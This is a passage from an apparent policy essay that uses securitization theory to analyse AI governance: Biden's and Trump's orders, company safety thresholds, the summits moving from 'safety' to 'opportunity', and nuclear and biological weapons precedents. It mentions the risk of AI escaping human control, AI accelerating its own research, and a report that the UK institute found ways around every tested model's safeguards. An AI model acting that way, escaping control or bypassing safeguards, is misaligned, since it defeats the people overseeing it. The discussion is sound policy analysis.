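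All of this fits Corry's description except the legal basis. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the free-market Mercatus Center described as a Cold War law for ensuring the nation's defence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023), the act gives presidents "sweeping authorities" over industry, and the order most likely used the part that lets the government demand information. The report quotes a commentator who found the choice surprising because presidents typically use the act in national emergencies.

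Republicans in Congress objected. Nancy Mace told a House committee in March 2024 that this use of the act appeared to be "executive overreach and quite frankly illegal" (The Washington Times, 2024), and that the new powers had "no logical sunset". The missing sunset is what makes the order odd, because emergency powers are supposed to end with the emergency, and a duty to report on a permanent risk has no natural end.

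Later in the same section, Biden cited a national emergency declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. He told the commerce secretary to draft rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, and he authorised the use of emergency economic powers to do this. This passage combines a hostile outsider, a declared emergency and a special power, which are the marks of a threat claim, although the measure was again record-keeping.

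Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is best read as riskification through security law. By Vuori's test of who gained new rights, the government gained a right to information that companies had previously shared voluntarily. That is a small change compared with a power to stop training. The coding by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells could not capture this, because the Defense Production Act takes up only a few words in a very long document. The duty to share information was also fragile because it depended on an executive order, which a later president can revoke alone, as Trump did in January 2025.

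### A threshold, a test and a safeguard

Companies have gone further than governments in setting procedures for managing AI risk. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen of them signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds.

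Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published such a framework before Seoul, and its release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how one works. The threshold was the ability to substantially help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's tests could not rule out that the new model had reached it, so the company added filters against dangerous answers and tightened its protection of the model's weights. Acting on an unconfirmed possibility in this way is precaution in Corry's sense.

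Another threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns the pace of AI research. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, capabilities may grow faster than people can test them. The threshold applies whether the company has observed such a speed-up or only expects one. Measuring a speed-up is harder than testing a model's knowledge of pathogens. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic used internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used its models for its February 2026 risk report, but did not publish most of this material.

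In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. The reviewers thought that the survey had too few respondents, that its questions were too coarse, and that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. On 5 November, METR published a separate assessment based on internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

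Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A risk claim can rest on such expectations, whereas an announcement of an invasion would not be credible on the same grounds. The statement is therefore one of the clearest cases of riskification in AI policy.

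The safeguard is the weak part because a filter can block a question about a pathogen, but nothing comparable stops a company's own researchers from working faster with better tools. Anthropic also has a strong reason to want the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. If that reading is right, the danger marked by the threshold is also the company's commercial goal.

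The European Union has tied the same three steps to a law. In July 2025 the European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold.

Companies that sign must examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They define tiers of risk, test the model against them and add safeguards. They may proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable, and they must explain that judgement to the Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but companies that decline, as Meta did, must still satisfy the AI Act in some other way.

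### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

In both Europe and California, then, developers write the limits they must follow. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that this reverses how risk management has historically worked. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and their main concern is military use of general-purpose models.

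Their model of good practice is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. He argued that technologists could measure a risk, but that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people per year, roughly the risk that people already accept in routine life.

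Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both jobs. In their view, developers and AI safety organisations cite an arms race with China and speculative risks of extinction to justify looser standards, and use engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" without their established meaning. A model that would fail the ordinary tests for a critical system could then be certified as safe and used in a weapon or a power grid. Their comparison with Starr exposes a real gap, because Anthropic's weapons threshold describes what a model can do but doesn't let a reader work out how many deaths, or what probability of them, the company would tolerate.

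Research on riskification in other policy areas gives this objection some support. Barquet and colleagues studied how four cities in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands prepared for floods and storms. In each city, treating these hazards as technical risks took them out of political argument and obscured their wider effects on society. This could happen without experts conspiring, because models and monitoring plans are hard for outsiders to dispute.

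Defenders of the company frameworks can reply that developers did not take these decisions away from anyone, because, as Khlaaf and Myers West themselves say, legislatures and international bodies have yet to agree on acceptable risks from AI. Without company thresholds, most places would so far have had none. Starr was also a technologist with an interest in the industry when he proposed his limit, so a proposal from inside an industry is not necessarily bad. A written threshold also gives critics something to check. METR could fault Anthropic's February report only because the report existed and stated a conclusion.

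The reply rebuts the charge of usurpation, but it does not show that the thresholds are set correctly. Publication helps outsiders only as far as the company shows them the evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative in its November assessment, saying it could help other developers move faster. The European arrangement answers more of the objection, because officials can challenge a company's reasoning under a law that an elected parliament passed. But the company still makes the first judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

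### Could risk management stop anything?

Risk management formally includes the option of a halt. The signatories at Seoul promised to halt if safeguards fail, and the European code has a similar condition. It is unclear whether a company would do so while its rivals continued. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that by early November the company had also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power. A pause would still be possible with commitments of that size, but every month of it would be very expensive.

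A government could impose a halt instead. The regulation of aircraft and medicines suggests that strict state control of AI would not require securitization first. Regulators in those industries approve products before sale, ground fleets and withdraw drugs under ordinary law, without anyone claiming that the nation's survival is at stake. The AI Act likewise allows the Commission to have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also compare AI with aircraft and medicines, but they think that a system in which the state registers, monitors and controls every model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first.

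Withdrawal has limits that matter for the gravest AI risks. It takes a product away from customers, but AI that speeds up AI research is used inside the laboratory. Aviation authorities also tend to ground a type of aircraft after a crash. To prevent irreversible harm, officials would have to act on a forecast, and forecasts are easy to dispute. Anthropic and METR, which have similar outlooks on AI risk, needed months of reports and reviews to come close to agreeing on what the evidence showed about one company.

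The United States has for now declined to write such a power into its rules. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the order explicitly rules out licensing or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer stays out. The report also mentions that the administration had taken a different approach with Anthropic, requiring it to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

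## How governments moved from AI safety to AI opportunity

Governments met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 for an "AI Safety Summit". By the time they met in New Delhi in February 2026, they had dropped "safety" from the names of the summit, the British and American institutes that test AI models, and the network linking such institutes. They often kept the word "security", so a loss of interest in danger does not fully explain the change.

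### Four ways for a threat to leave the agenda

Lene Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, compared case studies of desecuritization and found that scholars were using the word for four different processes.

In stabilization, people start to discuss an issue in other terms while the conflict behind it continues. During the Cold War détente, Western and Communist governments each accepted that the other side was there to stay, which allowed talks on subjects such as human rights, but either side could still have returned to emergency measures. In replacement, one threat fades while another takes its place, as when Turkey's leaders came to see Syria and Iran as less threatening and northern Iraq as more so.

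Rearticulation goes deeper because the parties resolve the grievance that made the issue a threat. Danes and Germans fought over their border region in 1848–50 and 1864, but a referendum in 1920 and later policies towards the minorities on each side turned it into an ordinary frontier. In silencing, an issue drops out of view without being resolved, which usually harms people who needed attention. After Sierra Leone's civil war, aid organisations described women who had fought in it as abductees and camp followers. They saw the men as fighters who might restart the war, and gave them money and help to return to civilian life that the women did not receive.

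Hansen treats her four forms of desecuritization as ideal types that real cases can mix. She also warns against calling everything outside security politics "desecuritized", since most issues were never security matters. That warning applies to AI, because the alarm of 2023 gave governments no emergency powers. The forms can still show how officials stop making a claim about danger, as long as nobody assumes that the claim had succeeded in making AI a security matter.

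### An order revoked in a list

Donald Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden's order is the 59th of 78 actions cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), between an order on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the introduction, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but doesn't mention AI.

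The revocation is a case of silencing, since Trump did not argue that powerful models had become less dangerous or that someone else was dealing with the danger. It also ended the duty that came closest to risk management, which required developers to report on their training and tests, so officials lost that information. But Trump kept the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which Biden had used for part of his order, and told Congress in March that it "remains in effect".

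Three days after the revocation, Trump explained it in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He called the earlier policies barriers to innovation and made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", partly for national security. He asked three advisers, including the national security adviser, to write an action plan and review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The word "safety" does not appear in Trump's order. Dominance implies a contest, so the order is an early sign of replacement, although Trump named no rival.

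### The Paris summit

The AI summits dropped the word "safety" from their name before Trump returned to office. A note by the Council of the European Union, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 and the AI Action Summit, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The name changed before the content did, since companies still made safety commitments in Seoul.

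France then changed the summit's content too. President Emmanuel Macron wanted an optimistic summit, and its main themes included innovation, investment and the environment, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). This fits stabilization best, because the hosts moved the discussion to other subjects but kept the summit in the series that began at Bletchley and did not deny the earlier worries.

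JD Vance, the American vice-president, was more direct, telling the summit, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety." He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). The host who introduced Shivaram's (2025) report on the speech for the American broadcaster NPR said the summit was becoming less and less about safety.

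Later in the same speech, Vance said that "hostile foreign adversaries" had turned AI into a weapon for surveillance and censorship, and that some authoritarian governments had stolen the technology to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. He said the administration would "block such efforts, full stop" and would keep adversaries from obtaining AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". The speech is the clearest case of replacement in the period, because Vance dismissed a danger from the technology and asked his listeners to act against one from other states.

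Vance warned governments at the summit that partnering with an authoritarian regime meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". But 58 countries, including China, signed the summit's joint statement, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over AI.

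The statement's signatories promised to narrow digital divides, prevent a few companies from dominating the market, and study AI's effects on jobs and energy use (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They set up a platform for public-interest AI and welcomed an energy observatory run with the International Energy Agency. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but the only risk they named was to "information integrity". They did not mention the catastrophic harm that governments had acknowledged at Bletchley, or the international scientific report on AI risks that the Bletchley governments had commissioned from Yoshua Bengio, which had come out less than two weeks earlier.

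The signatories started programmes on jobs, energy and inequality that people can argue about, which is what advocates of normal politics hope for. But the statement is a case of silencing on the gravest risks, because the signatories neither disputed the Bletchley warning nor said what had become of it.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, as Business Standard (2025) reported, but for different reasons. Vance objected to regulation, while the British government wanted the text to say more about national security and complained that it offered too little practical clarity on global governance.

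### New names for the safety institutes

| Body | Earlier name | Later name |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| United States | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025) |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

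Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference, three days after the Paris summit ended. The UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The institute would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with Rishi Sunak's 2023 promise that the institute would examine social harms as well as extreme ones.

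In his Munich speech, which the government published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". But he also called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic" and said that it "must be avoided at all costs". Citing Bengio's report, he raised the possibility that the danger might come from the models themselves. This language was stronger than anything governments had signed at Bletchley, where the agreed phrase was "unintended issues of control". The speech counts against the view that Britain silenced the risk of losing control.

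Kyle spoke of risks to the British people, their "way of life" and their country's sovereignty and stability, whereas the warnings of 2023 had been about humanity. Although he used the phrase "at all costs", he asked for no exceptional measures and promised that testing would not be a barrier to selling a model. The British renaming therefore only partly replaced one set of threats with another, since hostile states and criminals became the main concern but AI escaping human control remained a lesser one.

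People harmed by biased systems fared worse. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other programmes in his department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, were dealing with bias. The government was therefore still working on the problem, but it had taken it away from its best-known AI body and described the dangers that body still covered as the most serious ones. This resembles the treatment of Sierra Leone's female fighters, in a much milder form. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticised the change for a different reason, as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence.

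On 3 June 2025, American officials dropped "safety" from the title of their AI Safety Institute without adding "security". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). In the terms of securitization theory, he was accusing his predecessors of calling something a threat in order to gain powers over it. But he then promised that American systems would remain secure by "our national security standards".

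The center's new tasks show which dangers Lutnick accepted. Its staff would test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would search adversaries' AI systems for hidden backdoors and foreign influence. Replacement is again the best label for the change, but this time loss of human control was dropped from the list. Biden's order had included it among the three dangers that defined the models it covered, but it would be hard to classify as demonstrable because the worst version of it has never happened.

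It is less certain how much the center's work changed. FedScoop, a news site that covers technology in the federal government, judged that the center's main role had stayed more or less the same. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, from an advocacy group, reached a similar view and credits lawmakers of both parties and industry groups with preserving the institute's core mission.

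The international network chose a name that includes "measurement, evaluation and science" but neither "safety" nor "security". The name describes the members' work without suggesting that anything is dangerous, so it is a form of silencing, though possibly a useful one. Hansen imagines a government that stops raising public alarm about a disease such as HIV/AIDS and manages it as a technical matter, which lets officials protect funding for it from political fights. Similarly, scientists who test models for dangerous abilities may find it easier to keep American colleagues involved if the network's name doesn't sound like a criticism of American policy.

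### Brussels postpones and New Delhi changes the subject

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, with duties taking effect in stages. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It argued that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready. The proposal kept the main duties on makers of the most capable models.

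Stabilization is the closest of Hansen's forms of desecuritization, because officials now discussed the AI Act in terms of deadlines and compliance costs while the law still recognised the dangers. The label fits only loosely, because the Act was ordinary legislation from the start. The dispute over its timetable was also normal politics, since any change required the consent of the European Parliament and the member states.

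India called the next meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around people, planet and progress. It favoured subjects such as wider access to AI and its use in development, which matter more to many poorer countries than the behaviour of frontier models. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the final declaration, which called for secure, trustworthy and robust AI. The declaration contained no binding commitments and did not repeat the Bletchley warning of catastrophe, so on that point it is another case of silencing. The United States had refused to sign the Paris declaration but could endorse this one partly because so little in the text could restrain anyone.

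Between January 2025 and February 2026, governments stopped mentioning the danger they had described in 2023, talked about something else, or pointed to a different threat. None of these steps was a rearticulation, which would have required governments to show how they had dealt with the danger, for example through a reliable method of controlling advanced systems or an agreement on when to stop building them.

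### Was there an alarm to undo?

One explanation is that governments set out to desecuritize AI. Vance and Lutnick certainly meant to, at least for dangers that might justify regulation, and Trump's order put the same aim into policy. But Hansen points out that nobody can desecuritize an issue by announcing that it is no longer a threat, because the announcement keeps people talking about threats. Reporters could not repeat Vance's most quoted line, for example, without mentioning AI safety. The explanation also fits Washington better than it fits Macron, who chose his agenda before Trump took office, or Kyle, who kept warning of catastrophe.

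A second explanation is that the alarm of 2023 never succeeded, so governments had little to undo. There is strong evidence for this. The leaders who repeated the extinction warning gained no emergency powers from it, and Trump cancelled a duty to file reports rather than an emergency measure. On this view, the warnings of 2023 won attention but not acceptance, so the reversal in 2025 was less dramatic than it looked. However, this explanation doesn't account for the timing or for the security language that remained.

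The third explanation, replacement, accounts for that language. Andreas Behnke, one of the scholars Hansen discusses, argues that replacement is inevitable because a political community defines itself against an enemy and will find a new one when an old one fades. American and British officials behaved as he would predict. But the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had already written at length about China before the extinction warning came out, so the rival was older than the alarm it supposedly replaced. The signatories in Paris and New Delhi also named no enemy, which counts against Behnke's claim that there must always be one.

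The second explanation therefore accounts for most of the shift. The warning had produced no lasting powers, so it was easy to drop when a new American administration arrived with other priorities. Replacement explains what the US government, and to a lesser degree the UK government, put in its place, while deliberate desecuritization describes what a few American officials wanted.

### Lobbying and the search for investment

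Business groups welcomed the change. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in March, called Vance's remarks "a much-needed paradigm shift in AI strategy" and approved of no longer treating AI as inherently a safety issue. Praise after the speech shows what the Chamber wanted, but not that lobbying caused the speech. Khlaaf and Myers West make the stronger claim that AI companies influence American decision-makers in ways that the government's scientific advisers would not be allowed to.

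Vance gave the opposite account of lobbying, telling the summit that the firms asking most insistently for regulation were often those already ahead in the market. He said leaders should ask whether a safety rule would serve the public or the incumbent. Both accounts can be partly right, since a large laboratory may gain from licensing rules that keep out small competitors, while investors and chip makers gain from having no rules.

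The best-documented intervention came in May 2026, when the White House postponed a planned executive order on AI after objections from David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to Trump, and others. Zvi Mowshowitz, who described the episode in *AI #170*, expected only the order's provisions on critical infrastructure to survive, but Trump signed a voluntary version in June. People close to the industry could therefore delay a policy but not prevent one altogether.

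Competition for investment explains Europe's shift better than lobbying does. Macron used the Paris summit to announce about €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI across Europe. On the day Kyle renamed the British institute, his department announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and said it would seek similar deals with other leading companies. A government seeking investment or agreements from AI companies has a reason not to describe their products as a danger to humanity. Kyle argued that businesses would adopt AI only if they could trust it, which made security part of the case for growth.

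American pressure may have contributed to this shift. Vance said that the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening their rules on its technology companies. In the same week, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The Commission said that it saw no prospect of agreement on the law, and it plans its yearly programme over months, so the withdrawal may not have been a response to American pressure.

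### When is silence better than alarm?

Wæver would have reasons to welcome much of the shift from AI safety to AI opportunity. He thought that returning an issue to normal politics was usually better in the long term, because people can then bargain over it without an emergency silencing objections. He developed the idea from his work on dissidents in Communist Eastern Europe. Applied to AI, his argument implies that a government that fears extinction or a rival may take powers it never gives back.

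While the federal government was withdrawing its AI rules, California and New York passed laws on the most capable models. In May 2026, Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, which adds outside audits. All three states used ordinary legislative votes, and companies could argue against every clause.

The objection is that an issue can leave security politics without entering ordinary politics. Hansen's example is Yugoslavia, whose Communist government suppressed discussion of the massacres that Serbs and Croats had committed during the Second World War. After decades of silence, nationalists in the late 1980s used the unresolved memories to present the other group as a mortal threat. If an AI danger is real, silence about it deprives people of time to prepare and may leave them more willing to accept drastic measures when it becomes visible.

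Wæver preferred desecuritization in general but allowed that some prospects are "sufficiently worrisome that responsibility will entail securitisation in order to block the worst". He denied that any general rule could identify them in advance. Someone who thinks advanced AI may escape human control can therefore share his preference and still make an exception for AI. Disagreement over that exception is about the evidence of danger, and securitization theory cannot settle it.

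One practical test of this shift is whether the public can still find out about the danger and argue over it. The European delay passes, since the Commission had to publish its proposal and defend it before a parliament. Trump's revocation does badly because it ended reports that officials could have used to judge the risk. The British case is mixed. Kyle said in Munich that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of every model it tested. He also said that it would test models from any country, but that Britain could not discuss those results publicly and would share them with its allies.

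## Why rival great powers fail to act on threats to humanity

In 2025 American and British officials talked less about the danger AI might pose to everyone and more about hostile states. Great powers made a similar shift over the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Scholars compare such episodes using the idea of macrosecuritization, which Buzan and Wæver set out in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) to describe attempts to protect something larger than a state.

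### Why nations are easier to defend than humanity

The Copenhagen School had until then concentrated on what its members call the middle level of world politics, where states and nations face one another. Buzan and Wæver argue that most securitization happens there because political communities easily see each other as threats, and because people who speak for anything bigger or smaller than such a community struggle to find an audience. Humanity has no neighbours to fear, so anyone who speaks for it must instead present a technology or a change in the climate as the threat.

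Some claims above the middle level have nevertheless organised much of world politics. Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024) examines the four candidates for macrosecuritization that Buzan and Wæver proposed: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the global war on terror. A successful macrosecuritization connects smaller fears and ranks them. During the Cold War, for example, a government facing a local rebellion could present it as part of the struggle against communism and ask Washington for weapons.

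The Cold War was a macrosecuritization in which each camp claimed to defend a way of life that would suit all of humanity and saw the other camp as the threat. Warnings about nuclear war and climate change concern physical destruction that would spare neither side. The AI warnings of 2023 are of this second kind. From here on, "macrosecuritization" means an attempt to protect humanity as a whole.

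States also have stronger legal tools for acting on national threats than on threats to humanity. Most have rules for a national emergency, and declaring one immediately gives officials new powers. Vuori points out that when an international body declares a climate emergency, it recognises a threat but gives hardly anyone the power to act. A state can also meet most national threats alone or with its allies, whereas meeting a threat to everyone usually requires help from rivals and perhaps giving up some sovereignty.

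Even the most powerful state can't be sure of persuading others that something is a threat. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States won wide support for its war on terror, but in Indonesia the war on terror never gained the acceptance that anti-communism had. Anti-communism had matched an older local idea of "bad elements" who threatened the social order.

### Sears's explanation

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, asked why states so often fail to act against dangers that could destroy them all. He defended his dissertation on the subject at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), and died the following March.

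Sears began his argument by observing that no world body has both the authority to declare a threat to humanity and the power to act on it. The UN Security Council comes closest, but each of its five permanent members can veto its decisions. The great powers therefore decide together whether a macrosecuritization succeeds. Sears defined a great power as a state that could destroy humanity, and he thought the United States, Russia and China qualified. These states are both the main audience for a warning and the main actors who could issue an effective one.

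Great powers can understand the same danger in two ways. In the humanity frame, the technology itself is the threat, and governments should respond with mutual restraint, including limits on their own sovereignty. In the national frame, the threat is a rival that may get the technology first, and governments should respond with deterrence and a faster programme at home. The frames compete because a measure that makes sense in one looks reckless in the other. For example, a government worried about humanity might open its laboratories to foreign inspectors, whom a government worried about a rival would treat as spies.

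Sears named three variables that tip the balance between the frames:

- **The stability of the distribution of power.** When power is shifting, a state that accepts restraint may throw away a lead or fix itself in second place.
- **The power and interests of domestic securitizing actors.** Scientists may warn a president about humanity while generals warn about an enemy, and the outcome depends partly on who has better access.
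- **Leaders' beliefs about threats.** A president or general secretary has to find the common danger believable, and more frightening than the other side.

The great powers can agree on extraordinary action if these conditions favour the humanity frame. If the national frame is favoured instead, each power fears its rival more than the shared danger, and macrosecuritization fails.

Sears applied the idea to ten attempts to securitize threats to humanity. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 essay based on his dissertation, lists them. The four on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole succeeded at least in part. The other six failed, including those on AI, global warming and a complete ban on nuclear weapons. He studied three of the ten in depth.

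### The atomic bomb, 1942–1946

The United States began building the atomic bomb in 1942, largely out of fear that Germany would build one first. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and to seek joint control before the weapon was ready. They refused, and agreed to have officials look into whether Bohr might leak information to the Russians. Secrecy made it harder to challenge the treatment of the bomb as a matter of national security, because most people who might have argued against it did not know the project existed.

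After Hiroshima, the framing of atomic weapons as a threat to humanity quickly gained ground. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international action to prevent the destructive use of atomic energy, and in January 1946 the UN General Assembly created a commission to propose ways of doing this. American advisers, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer prominent among them, concluded that inspections alone could not stop a state from diverting fuel from power plants to bombs. They proposed an international authority that would control the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself.

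Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's appointed delegate, presented the American plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. He opened his speech by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis Jones, 2025, *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*). Baruch kept the international authority and added that no state could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

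Unlike the one-sentence statement on AI of 2023, the Baruch Plan named a threat, proposed a measure far outside normal politics, and asked a particular audience to accept both. The Soviet Union, whose acceptance mattered most, refused. Five days after Baruch's speech, its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with states banning and destroying atomic weapons first and settling the controls afterwards. In December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

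The United States and the Soviet Union each had good reason to fear the other's timetable for nuclear disarmament. The American timetable required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspection while the United States still had the bomb, and the Soviet timetable required the United States to disarm before anyone could inspect Soviet laboratories.

All three of Sears's variables favoured the national frame. The war had destroyed the old balance of power, and nobody knew how long the American monopoly would last. Most of the physicists who campaigned for international control began after the wartime project had ended, and *Against Aschenbrenner* notes that by then they had lost much of their influence and access. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2026) portrays Truman as only half persuaded that the bomb endangered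 humanity and Stalin as never having seriously considered the idea.

Both governments behaved accordingly. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In July 1946, while the commission was meeting, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. On 1 August Truman signed a law that denied atomic secrets even to Britain, a partner in the wartime bomb project.

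Still, distrust alone might have caused the plan to fail. Even if both leaders had put humanity first, neither could have been sure what the other was building. Sears's theory and a simpler theory of distrust both predict the failure in 1946, so the case is consistent with his theory but does not show that the choice of frame caused the outcome.

### Biological weapons, 1968–1972

In 1968 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons, separate from any treaty on chemical weapons. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, warning that they could cause global epidemics and damage the health of future generations. The Soviet Union had wanted a single treaty for both kinds of weapon but dropped that demand in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

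A 1925 treaty had banned the use of biological weapons in war, and the 1972 convention also bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. Its first article covers agents and toxins in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes" (quoted in E-International Relations' *The Threat of Biological Weapons*). States had never before agreed to give up a whole class of weapons, and in the preamble they claimed to do so for the sake of all mankind.

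Conditions for an agreement were much better than in 1946. The two superpowers were approaching parity in nuclear arms, so neither had to fear that a ban on biological weapons would upset the balance between them. Biological weapons had few powerful defenders in Washington, where many officials doubted that an army could control a disease after releasing it. Scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had access to the White House and argued against the weapons. Nixon thought nuclear weapons were enough of a deterrent.

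These facts fit Sears's theory, but they also make this an easy case. Biological weapons are cheap compared with nuclear warheads, and a ban would discourage weaker states from acquiring a weapon that could threaten the United States. For Nixon's officials, national security and the safety of humanity were both reasons to support the treaty. They did not have to put humanity ahead of national security, as policymakers would have had to in 1946.

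The Soviet Union then broke the treaty on an enormous scale. From 1973 it expanded its secret programme through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. In the tribute *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023), a researcher at Cambridge, asks whether the treaty should count as a success, given that the Soviet programme was the largest ever and the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons.

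The Biological Weapons Convention counts as a success if the outcome being studied is public agreement among the great powers, but the danger to humanity from Soviet laboratories was greater a decade after the signing than before it. Soviet leaders had publicly endorsed treating biological weapons as a threat to humanity while secretly treating them as a matter of national security.

The treaty made this easy because it provides for no inspectors, and a state that suspects a violation must complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action. The great powers accepted this ban without intrusive controls in 1972, after rejecting a plan that included them in 1946. The United States destroyed its stocks because of Nixon's decision in 1969, not because of the treaty. No government now openly claims to have biological weapons, and the convention may deserve some credit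 for that. But Belfield's question shows that an agreement can look like macrosecuritization while one party uses it as cover.

### AI as a failure before the alarm of 2023

Sears's AI case starts in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race. Sears concluded that the attempt to make AI a security matter for all humanity had failed. Governments had taken up AI as a means to national supremacy. He expected the growing rivalry between the United States and China to make agreement on such dangers harder.

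He reached this conclusion a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and seven months before the industry's leaders signed the statement on extinction, so he could not have fitted his theory to the events of 2023. Those events are therefore a fair test of the theory, and it did well. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, but neither accepted an extraordinary measure, and within two years the US government was again talking about dominance. The talks between the two countries in 2026 are a harder test of the theory.

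When Baruch presented his plan in 1946, the United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not give up building one until the Americans gave up theirs. *Against Aschenbrenner*, which mainly criticises a call for an American race to superintelligence, contrasts this with superintelligence, which nobody has yet. An agreement to forgo it would therefore not require one side to disarm first. Such an agreement becomes harder to reach as systems improve, because a country that is clearly ahead has more to lose from stopping.

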